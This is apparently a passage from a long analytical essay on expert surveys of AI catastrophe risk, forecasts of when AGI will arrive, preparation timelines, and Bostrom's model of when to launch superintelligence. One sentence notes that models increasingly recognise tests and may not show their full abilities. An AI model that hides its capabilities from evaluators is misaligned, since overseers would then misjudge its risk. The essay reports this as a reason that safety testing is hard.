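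If sceptics decline the survey, as Dietterich did, and worried researchers accept, the results will exaggerate concern. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, adds that junior people and those who want to be heard are more likely to reply, and that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. AI Impacts has also received money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned about existential risk.

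Grace has answers to most of these objections. The invitation did not mention extinction, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the extinction questions. Much of the money raised for the survey went to paying respondents, to reduce bias in who responded. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to respond and gave higher risk estimates, so their absence would have lowered the result. A response rate of 15% is also normal for a survey of this size. Grace contrasts it with 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues, calculated by dividing the number of surveys they analysed by the number of invitations they sent, although they report a higher rate themselves.

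A rough calculation suggests that some nonresponse bias would not change the 5% median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If a tenth of nonrespondents skipped the survey because they think the idea is nonsense, and the rest resemble the respondents, that share would fall to about 53% of everyone invited, and the median would stay at 5%. For the median to fall below 5%, about one in six nonrespondents would have to have skipped the survey for that reason.

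There is almost no direct evidence of the real proportion. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link where they could explain why. Twelve used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Twelve volunteers out of tens of thousands of people are too few to establish the proportion. It is safe to say that a large minority of AI researchers, and probably a majority, saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

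Grace's strongest reply is that committed campaigners cannot be the reason for the headline figure, because respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone. The survey asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%.

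The same result strengthens Dietterich's other point. If people who can barely remember considering a question give the same median as everyone else, respondents may be choosing 5% to express a general feeling that the risk is small but real. Grace accepts that the forecasts are rough, but points out that the survey disproved the earlier claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction.

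### Does 5% really mean 5%?

People are bad at expressing small probabilities. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. One group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

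If AI researchers reacted as strongly, a median estimate of 5% could fall to one in 20 million. Grace thinks this is unlikely. A researcher who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which can hardly be rounded versions of a tiny fraction. Those who had thought most about the subject had presumably seen other examples of rare events, and they gave similar or slightly higher estimates.

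These are good reasons to doubt that the true median is one in millions. They are weaker reasons to doubt a smaller shift, such as from 5% to 1%. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with AI researchers, though it would be easy to include in the next survey.

The 5% is also hard to interpret because the question combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace says some evidence suggests that respondents put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction, and several wrote in other disasters. News stories that reported a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore probably overstated what the median researcher believed. AI experts in the 2022 tournament may have given a lower figure, 3%, partly because they estimated extinction alone and only up to 2100.

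### What forecasting records show

Experts in a subject often forecast it poorly, and one of the 2023 forecasts has already proved too slow. AI Impacts' respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could develop publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem, so they expected the mathematics no earlier than the 2040s. By October 2026, OpenAI was releasing collections of new mathematical results, and Klainerman cites a *Le Monde* article whose headline quotes the complaint "They have annihilated my field of research".

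The researchers were wrong by about two decades on a question about AI's abilities, a subject they know far better than politics or war. Averaging thousands of answers cancels errors in different directions, but not an error that most people share. We cannot tell from this error whether their estimates of catastrophe are too high or too low. If AI gains these abilities earlier, there is less time to prepare, which would raise the risk, but someone who misjudged what AI can do may also have misjudged how hard it is to control.

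Superforecasters have better records in general, which is a reason to take their 0.38% seriously. But those records come from questions that were resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a record on questions about 2100. Superforecasters also take AI risk seriously, and their 70% for a smaller disaster was higher than the experts' figure. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about how often a serious accident would go on to end humanity, and no accident so far has tested that.

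Even short-term forecasts can be hard to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 25% chance that US, UK or EU authorities would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because both models had already been released, so a forecaster who had expected governments to act soon got no credit for it.

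Some researchers think surveys should not ask for these probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the numbers hide uncertainty and diversity of opinion, and Karanam values expert answers as evidence of current perceptions of risk, not as predictions. A median alone does hide a lot. In 2023, 64% of AI Impacts' respondents gave some chance to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one, and most of the safety leaders' answers were far from their median of 25%. But leaving out the numbers would make the disagreement harder to see, because two researchers can both say they are "concerned" about AI when one means a chance of one in a thousand and the other means one in two.

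## When do experts expect human-level AI?

Experts' forecasts for human-level AI range from the next two or three years to the second half of the century. In spring 2026, answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts implied even odds of AGI by about 2057. Two months earlier, the median AI safety leader had put even odds at 2033. The gap comes partly from different definitions, and partly from who answered and whether they think recent trends will last.

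| Who answered | When | What must exist | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts polled by two philosophers | 2012–13 | A machine that does most human professions as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| AI researchers | 2016 | HLMI | 2061 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | HLMI | 2060 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Forecasters recruited online | Around the start of 2025 | HLMI | 2030 |
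| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI able to automate over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
| Panel of AI experts | April to May 2026 | AGI, in the opinion of most of the panel | About 2057 |

### What the panel's 2050 means

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, and in what year that would happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it will happen. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

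The year 2050 therefore applies only to futures in which the panel does agree this century. To get the overall chance for each date, multiply by 0.8:

- By 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- By 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- By 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

If the probability rises evenly from 40% in 2050 to 60% in 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057.

That date is approximate. The probability likely rises faster at the start of the period than at the end, which would make the date slightly earlier. Multiplying the two medians also gives only an approximation, because the expert with the median answer to the first question may not have the median answer to the second. An exact figure would require each panelist's answers to both questions.

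The institute asked about agreement because it needs some way to settle the question, and nobody is going to test a system on 90% of the tasks in every desk job. Agreement could come late. If AGI exists in 2040 but half the panel is unconvinced until 2044, the correct answer is 2044. A system that its developer keeps for internal use would not count, because the definition requires it to be on sale, and if AGI caused a catastrophe, the panel might not survive to answer. Agreement could also come early, if an impressive system convinces most panelists before anyone has checked the less glamorous occupations.

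This kind of wording can easily mislead. In an earlier question, from 2025, the institute asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for AI progress. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is 51% sure of rapid progress, and thinks everybody would recognise it, has no obvious answer to a question about shares. The institute corrected its report after readers objected. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for a probability.

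Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047. The panel's next wave, in May and June, covered risks from AI instead, so the panel's AGI forecast predates this autumn's mathematical results and METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up.

### Safety leaders and company founders

Half of the dates given by the 59 safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 fell between 2031 and 2036. The latest was 2045, twelve years before the panel's converted date. The median year for a 25% chance was 2030.

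The definition does not easily explain why they were so much earlier. AI that could automate over 90% of the roles in the economy would need to do a lot of physical work, which the panel's definition leaves out. Several respondents said robots had pushed their dates back, in one case by one to three years. But the panel's definition covers every desk occupation and requires AI to do better work than nine in ten professionals, so neither definition is clearly harder to meet.

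Selection is a more likely explanation, and it may also explain this group's high estimates of risk. Someone who expects AGI in 2070 has little reason to spend a career preparing for it. Surveys of AI researchers may have a milder version of the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that these surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their field.

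Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives even earlier dates, which moved closer during 2026. According to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report by 澎湃新闻, Hassabis said in April that AGI was very likely within five years, in June that it would take three to five years, and in October that it would take two to three. The October range runs from late 2028 to late 2029. Kanchwala (2026) points out in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that other outlets cite different figures for his earlier forecasts, so exactly how his timeline changed is disputed.

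Hassabis has in mind a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hardly any human could pass this test, so it is much harder than doing most office jobs well. Hassabis gave no probability for his forecast range, so it is hard to compare with a survey median. 澎湃新闻 traces his confidence partly to progress at his drug-design company, Isomorphic Labs, but specialised chemistry software is weak evidence about the full range of human abilities.

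Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, said in September that it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). The new DeepMind Institute, which Legg and Hassabis direct with a Google colleague, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, and expects the gaps in today's systems to close soon. Since at least 2011, Legg has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He now applies that forecast to "minimal AGI", a system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. Such a system could arrive years before one that passes Hassabis' test.

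### Two dates from one survey

The 2023 AI Impacts survey shows how much wording alone can change a forecast date. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI (all tasks) by 2047 and of full automation (all occupations) by 2116. The two are close in meaning, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. The dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart, 2027 and 2037.

Even the form of the answer affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents were given years and asked for probabilities, and the other half were given probabilities and asked for years. Those given years put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while those given probabilities put it 17 years away. That difference is larger than the 13-year drop in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023. The drop still seems real, because even 34 years is shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

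Turning the answers into one date also takes judgement. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts fit a curve to each person's few answers, then combine the curves. Respondents who were given years were usually given none more than 50 years ahead, so a date 93 years ahead depends partly on the shape of curve the analysts chose.

Averaging can make late dates very unstable. Suppose 51 out of 100 experts are sure that full automation will come in 2035 and the other 49 are sure it will come in 2135. Their average curve passes 50% in 2035, but if two of the 51 switch sides, it passes 50% in 2135. Real answers are more spread out, but the same effect may be one reason the date for full automation went from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022 and then to 2116 a year later.

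Older surveys are a poor guide to whether experts have changed their minds. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the median estimate was a one in two chance of human-level AI by 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. The 2016 AI Impacts survey gave a later median date, 2061. But the earlier poll covered different people and set a lower bar for human-level AI, so the two results don't show that experts became more cautious.

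### Extending a trend

People who give early dates usually start from a trend. The best known comes from METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then runs a model on the same tasks. The model succeeds less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time. A result of three hours means that the model can do work that takes an expert three hours, though the model may finish it in minutes.

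METR's first study, in 2025, found that this length doubled about every seven months, and faster towards the end of the period. In May 2026 the 80% figure was just over three hours. Reaching 160 hours, a working month, would take a little under six more doublings. That would happen around September 2029 if each doubling takes seven months, or in spring 2028 if each takes four.

The panel expected slower progress than the trend implies. Its median expert gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour tasks by 2030. The superforecasters gave the same odds for 2028, and the public for 2037. When the survey opened, the best result was 1.5 hours, which is 2.4 doublings short of eight hours. Even at seven months per doubling, AI would reach eight hours in about September 2027. The median expert must have expected a marked slowdown or given the trend little weight.

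The graph alone is not a reliable guide to when AGI will arrive. The tasks are all software, and nobody knows what task length would correspond to human level. The AI Futures Project says in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it is unclear whether any finite length would be enough even to fully automate programming. Forecasters also disagree about whether the doublings will speed up.

That second disagreement matters a lot. If every doubling takes six months, tasks get about a thousand times longer in five years. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months, so task length becomes infinite within the same five years. After the first year, the two curves differ by only about a tenth of a doubling, which is too little to notice in noisy data.

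The AI Futures Project now gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, guesses that the speed-up was twofold in mid-2026 and that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months. He also guesses that at a twentyfold speed-up, a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. On those guesses, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, reaching that point in spring 2028. If the true speed-up in mid-2026 was only 1.2, the gain would start at 0.2 and take 33 months to reach 19.

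Two other methods, one based on task length and one on company revenue, gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Kokotajlo guessed the inputs for all three methods, and the group accepts that its members may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Another member lowered the model's estimate of the chance of an automated programmer by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, to allow for unforeseen problems. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. An AI that replaces programmers would still fall short of the group's standard for AGI, which is matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

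### Arguments from bottlenecks

People who give later dates argue that the trends will run out, or that they measure the wrong thing.

A trend can end when it depends on something that cannot keep growing. Better models have so far needed much more computing power, which Hassabis in April called the biggest bottleneck. If training a leading model cost $1 billion and the cost tripled every year, it would reach $243 billion after five years and $729 billion after six, more than almost any organisation could pay. Data could run short too. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks accounting for data properly would probably make the dates a little later.

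On this argument, there can be a high chance of AGI soon but a long wait if it doesn't come, because AI advances quickly while spending grows fast and more slowly once that growth slows. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195.

The other argument is about what benchmarks measure. Their tasks tend to be tidy, with quick feedback and one thing to do at a time, while real research involves many parallel jobs and millions of lines of code. People who expect the same benchmark scores next year can therefore still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. The research group Epoch AI says that views on this gap between benchmarks and real research are a crucial difference between Lifland, whose median for AGI was then about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away.

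Bottlenecks also affect some definitions more than others. Suppose AI masters 99 out of 100 tasks by 2032 and the last one, perhaps a delicate manual repair, in 2055. HLMI would arrive in 2055, but the panel's AGI could arrive in 2032 because its definition excludes physical work and allows exceptions. This may be the best reason to expect even people who agree about the technology to give widely different dates.

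Bottleneck arguments often list what AI cannot do today, which weakens them because that list has been getting shorter quickly. Automated research could also remove some bottlenecks, for example by finding ways to train models with less computing power, though it would help less with bottlenecks involving robots or power stations.

### How past forecasts have fared

Early forecasts of human-level AI were far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. More recently, experts' expected dates moved later for 15 of 18 milestones that AI Impacts asked about in both 2016 and 2023.

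Since about 2024, most of the errors have instead been underestimates of AI progress. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

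The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a better forecast from the institute's panel, whose median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem or substantially help by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the advance in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

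Experts also underestimated progress in programming. In late 2025 the median expert on the panel predicted that the best score on the hard part of a programming benchmark would be 14% in 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd, who had forecast 23%, says the best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

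At least one group did better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
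| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark scores well but revenue and public opinion badly. Within the group, those who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the scores about as well as those who expected it sooner, so accurate forecasts of next year's scores give little reason to favor early dates for AGI over later ones.

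The AI Futures Project has also been grading *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within a few years. It finds that progress has run at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The group is judging its own forecast, but it does report misses. The scenario had the Chinese government merging its AI companies' projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth and employment.

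People who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and programming may well have underestimated it in other work too. That is a reason to move the panel's date earlier, but it doesn't show how much earlier. Forecasters missed by a year or two on some benchmarks and apparently by 28 years on the mathematics problem. All of these tasks had checkable answers, and AI improves fastest on such tasks. A better test will come by January 2028. Kanchwala reports that in January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would outperform nearly everyone at nearly everything in two to three years.

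## Why prepare before anyone knows the date?

Safety work has to be ready before human-level AI arrives, and much of it takes years. The main question is whether there is enough time to finish it, which people can judge without knowing the exact date. A ten-year programme that starts now would probably finish in time if the expert panel's forecast is right, but would probably finish late if the safety leaders' dates are right. Starting early also has drawbacks, because early rules may target the wrong technology, and measures that slow AI down also postpone its benefits.

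### What takes years

Some preparation has to happen in sequence. Researchers have to find a way to inspect a model's goals before anyone can write a good standard for doing so, and inspectors can't be trained to apply the standard until it's written. If the research takes five years, agreeing on the standard takes two, and training the inspectors takes three, the whole programme takes ten. More money could shorten some of these steps, but it wouldn't allow them to happen at the same time.

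Laws are also slow. Bengio and colleagues point out that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared about halfway between those dates, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had hardly covered.

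Treaties can take even longer. Countries negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade before they began signing it in 1993, and it took effect four years later. Each party to a treaty also needs a way to check that the others are complying. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the Oxford researcher gives an example from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bomber fleets, and each had to prove to the other that it had done so. Eventually somebody thought of sawing the aircraft in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord says people come up with such ideas only after thinking about a problem for a long time. An AI treaty would need a similar way to check data centres, because spy planes can't photograph the software running inside them.

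### The chance of finishing too late

The forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a rough chance that a ten-year programme would finish after AGI arrives.

| Programme starts | Programme ends | Chance that AGI comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Now | End of 2036 | About 15% |
| 2029 | 2039 | 20% |
| 2040 | 2050 | 40% |
| 2055 | 2065 | 60% |

The first row assumes that the 20% for 2039 builds up evenly from today. On these figures, delaying the start from 2029 to 2040 doubles the chance of finishing too late, and each year of delay adds a little under two percentage points.

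The safety leaders' median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. If that estimate is right, a ten-year programme that starts now will probably finish too late, and a programme could last only six or seven years to have an even chance of finishing in time. Their median date for a 25% chance was 2030, so each year of delay in finishing between 2030 and 2033 adds about eight percentage points to the chance of being late.

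AGI is only a rough deadline for preparation, because some dangerous abilities will come earlier. A late programme can still be useful, since having partly trained inspectors is better than having none.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that people should plan for the whole range of plausible dates rather than pick one. Ord's median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

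Ord expects government ministers to hear that experts disagree and mistakenly adopt whichever date suits them. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as before because experts also find it credible that it won't.

Another mistake is to wait until the uncertainty goes away. Ord thinks it is very unlikely to go away before the events themselves, when only blunt, hurried responses will be left. The record of AI forecasting supports this view. AI seems to have solved a famous mathematical problem less than two years after researchers' median forecast put such a result decades away.

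Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to put more effort into early dates than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. But people who already work on AI safety may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and sees a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. In online comments on *Broad Timelines*, one reader agreed about the wide range of dates but thought most people should still focus on early ones, where their work can have more effect. Ord partly agrees, because fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, so each person's work counts for more today.

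The same reasoning applies to the choice between quick partial measures and slow thorough ones. Suppose a quick plan takes two years and would prevent 30% of the harm, while a slow plan takes ten years and would prevent 70%. On the panel's forecast, the quick plan has about a 97% chance of being ready in time and the slow plan about 85%. On average, the quick plan prevents 0.97 × 30 = 29% of the harm and the slow plan 0.85 × 70 = 60%. Someone closer to the safety leaders' view might give the quick plan a 90% chance and the slow plan 35%, making the averages 27% and 25%. The slow plan is therefore the worse choice only if it is quite unlikely to be ready in time.

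Governments can often pass a quick rule while they work on a thorough standard. A rule that developers must report serious accidents could take effect within a year or two, and the reports would then help the people working on the standard. But a weak early law can get in the way of a thorough standard, because parliament may not return to the subject for years and companies that have paid to comply with the law will have a reason to defend it.

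### The case for waiting

The simplest reason to wait used to be that human-level AI was too far away. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that it was once reasonable to argue that preparing would be a waste of time. She cites an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. The panel now forecasts a roughly 15% chance by about the same date, although the definitions differ.

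Toner goes too far in arguing that even sceptics now expect human-level AI within about twenty years. The panel's forecast implies a 60% chance that AGI will come after 2050 or not at all this century. But a small chance of an early date is enough to justify some preparation, so the argument that AGI is too far off to prepare for has become weak, even for people who accept the panel's later dates.

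A better reason to wait is that early rules may target the wrong technology. Some current rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than regulators expected. A policy's usefulness can also depend on when AI arrives. Ord warns that American limits on chip exports may make sense if AI arrives soon, but if it arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry.

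A regulator who waits two years will also know more about which accidents happen and which safeguards work. But because AI changes quickly and evidence about its risks arrives slowly, policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may lock in rules that do nothing or cause harm, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society unprotected.

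The dilemma is worst for detailed rules that are hard to repeal. It is much milder for research and training, because inspectors who have learned to test one kind of model can learn to test the next.

### Measures that help on any timeline

Governments can also get the evidence sooner. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures such as safety tests, published safety plans, whistleblower protection and accident reporting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of where AI researchers agree, recommends that policymakers get more transparency and reporting from frontier developers. If AGI turns out to be decades away, these measures will have been a small burden and will have improved the rules that follow. If it comes soon, they may give the only warning, though someone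 will still have to act on it.

"If-then" commitments are another way to deal with the dilemma. A developer or government decides now what it will do if a model reaches a certain ability, and takes on most of the burden only if that happens. For example, a company might promise stronger protection against theft once a model can break into well-defended networks. The weakness is that tests may underestimate a model's ability, since models increasingly recognise tests and may not show everything they can do.

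Society can also prepare for abilities it cannot keep out of the wrong hands. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that such adaptation is a crucial complement to changing what AI systems can do. Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the first model with a dangerous ability is expensive, and only a few companies can build it. Matching it then quickly becomes cheaper, and what took a world-class computing cluster often needs only a good laptop within a couple of years. Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

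To prepare for hacking, Toner suggests teaching the operators of power grids and water systems what to expect, and building the newest AI into defensive software before attackers have anything as good. For biological attacks, Toner's suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring disease and stockpiling protective equipment. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open models, and forecasters can do so by predicting abilities earlier. Toner opposes trying to block access forever, because governments would have to watch computers that keep getting smaller and more numerous.

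The buffer may already be too short for some preparations. Open models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, which is enough time to install urgent software updates but not to retrain the staff of a national power grid. Toner concedes that the plan could fail if AI advances very quickly, and doubts that it would work against loss of control, where the danger comes from the most advanced system itself and may arrive with no buffer.

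False alarms are also possible. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, but the trial of mid-2025 models found no significant benefit to novices. Disease monitoring and stocks of masks would still help in a natural pandemic, so early preparation would not have been wasted.

### What a year's delay would gain and cost

Most preparation does not delay AI. Training inspectors costs money but keeps no medicine from anybody. A measure that slows AI down has to meet a stricter test. A year's delay is worthwhile if:

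fall in the chance of catastrophe × what a catastrophe would destroy > benefits lost in that year + harm caused by the delay

Nick Bostrom's argument starts with the roughly 170,000 people who die every day, or 62 million a year, about 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose a successful launch of superintelligence would end all these deaths at once and a failed one would kill everybody. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If AI would at first prevent only a tenth of deaths, a cut of about 0.075 points would be enough.

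Only the number of deaths is well known. Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research lowers the risk. Nobody knows how quickly AI would save lives either, since new treatments would still have to pass clinical trials. The loss from a catastrophe depends partly on ethics, because it is far larger if future generations count. The harm from the delay itself depends on how governments carry out the delay.

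Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds a model of this choice for people alive today. It can be rearranged into a rule, which is to keep waiting as long as

r × P > m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

Here P is the current chance that a launch would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. The yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes is m₀ before a launch and m₁ after a successful one. The left side is the risk that waiting removes. The right side is the chance of dying during the wait and so missing a launch that would have gone well, minus a small amount for the life people enjoy while they wait.

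Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, which corresponds to 40 more years of life on average. He sets m₁ at about 0.07%, the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give people about 1,400 more years. These values give the following best waiting times.

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% | Risk at which waiting stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 69% |
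| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |

In the model, the optimal wait is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate speed. If the work is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. In the middle row, the optimal choice is to launch at a 19% risk of killing everyone, because survivors would gain so many years of life. If the only alternative were never to build superintelligence, the same assumptions would justify a risk of up to 97%.

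These results depend heavily on the assumptions about death and medicine. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the eight-month wait in the table would become almost 11 years. Bostrom also assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, more than three times the actual rate of 0.75%. In the model, everyone has the same chance of dying every year, whereas most real deaths come in old age, so it overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. With the actual death rate, the wait in the middle row would end when the risk fell to about 6%, not 19%.

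The best time to launch also differs from person to person. If safety work proceeds at the pace in the middle row, someone with 60 years left to live should wait until the risk falls to about 13%, while someone with nine years left should already accept a 51% risk. Bostrom notes that caring about one's grandchildren favours a later launch, while caring about one's parents favours an earlier one.

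The model's largest omission is people who are not yet born, whom it leaves out deliberately. Bostrom's earlier work found that very long delays could be justified if they protected humanity's whole future. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that considering only living people "obviously shouldn't be the basis of societal decision-making". One reply was that governments usually take an even narrower view, caring little about living people in other countries. Many governments do take that view, but this doesn't show that they are right to.

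*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs AI risk against other threats to humanity as a whole. In the model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would reduce AI risk only by as much as a year of waiting adds in risk from other disasters. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. People who agree on how dangerous AI is may therefore still disagree about whether to delay it, because they disagree about whose lives count.

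A delay can also backfire. If governments pause AI development too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. If a pause exempts the military, development may move there, with less public oversight. Bostrom does not think the model supports any particular policy by itself.

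Bostrom thinks the timing of a pause matters. Researchers can learn much more from a finished system than from its predecessors, so a few months of testing just before its wide release may achieve more than the same amount of testing years earlier. In versions of his model that include this effect, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years. The length of the pause should depend on the results of safety tests.

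Even this plan requires early preparation. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, the two countries might suspend large training runs for a limited time while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. The inspectors, the tests and an agreement on who could enter the data centres would all have to be ready before the pause began.

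## Have safety concerns changed the pace of AI, or the forecasts?

Worry about AI's dangers has delayed a few models by weeks, but there is no sign that it has slowed the field as a whole. It may even have sped AI up, because some of the people most worried about AI founded companies to build it. The evidence that worry also distorts forecasts is strongest for small groups of people who chose to work on AI risk, and weaker for the larger surveys.

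### From a pause to "pacing"

No leading company adopted the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in its open letter of March 2023. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. In October 2025 the institute published a second statement, whose signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. No leading AI country has imposed such a ban.

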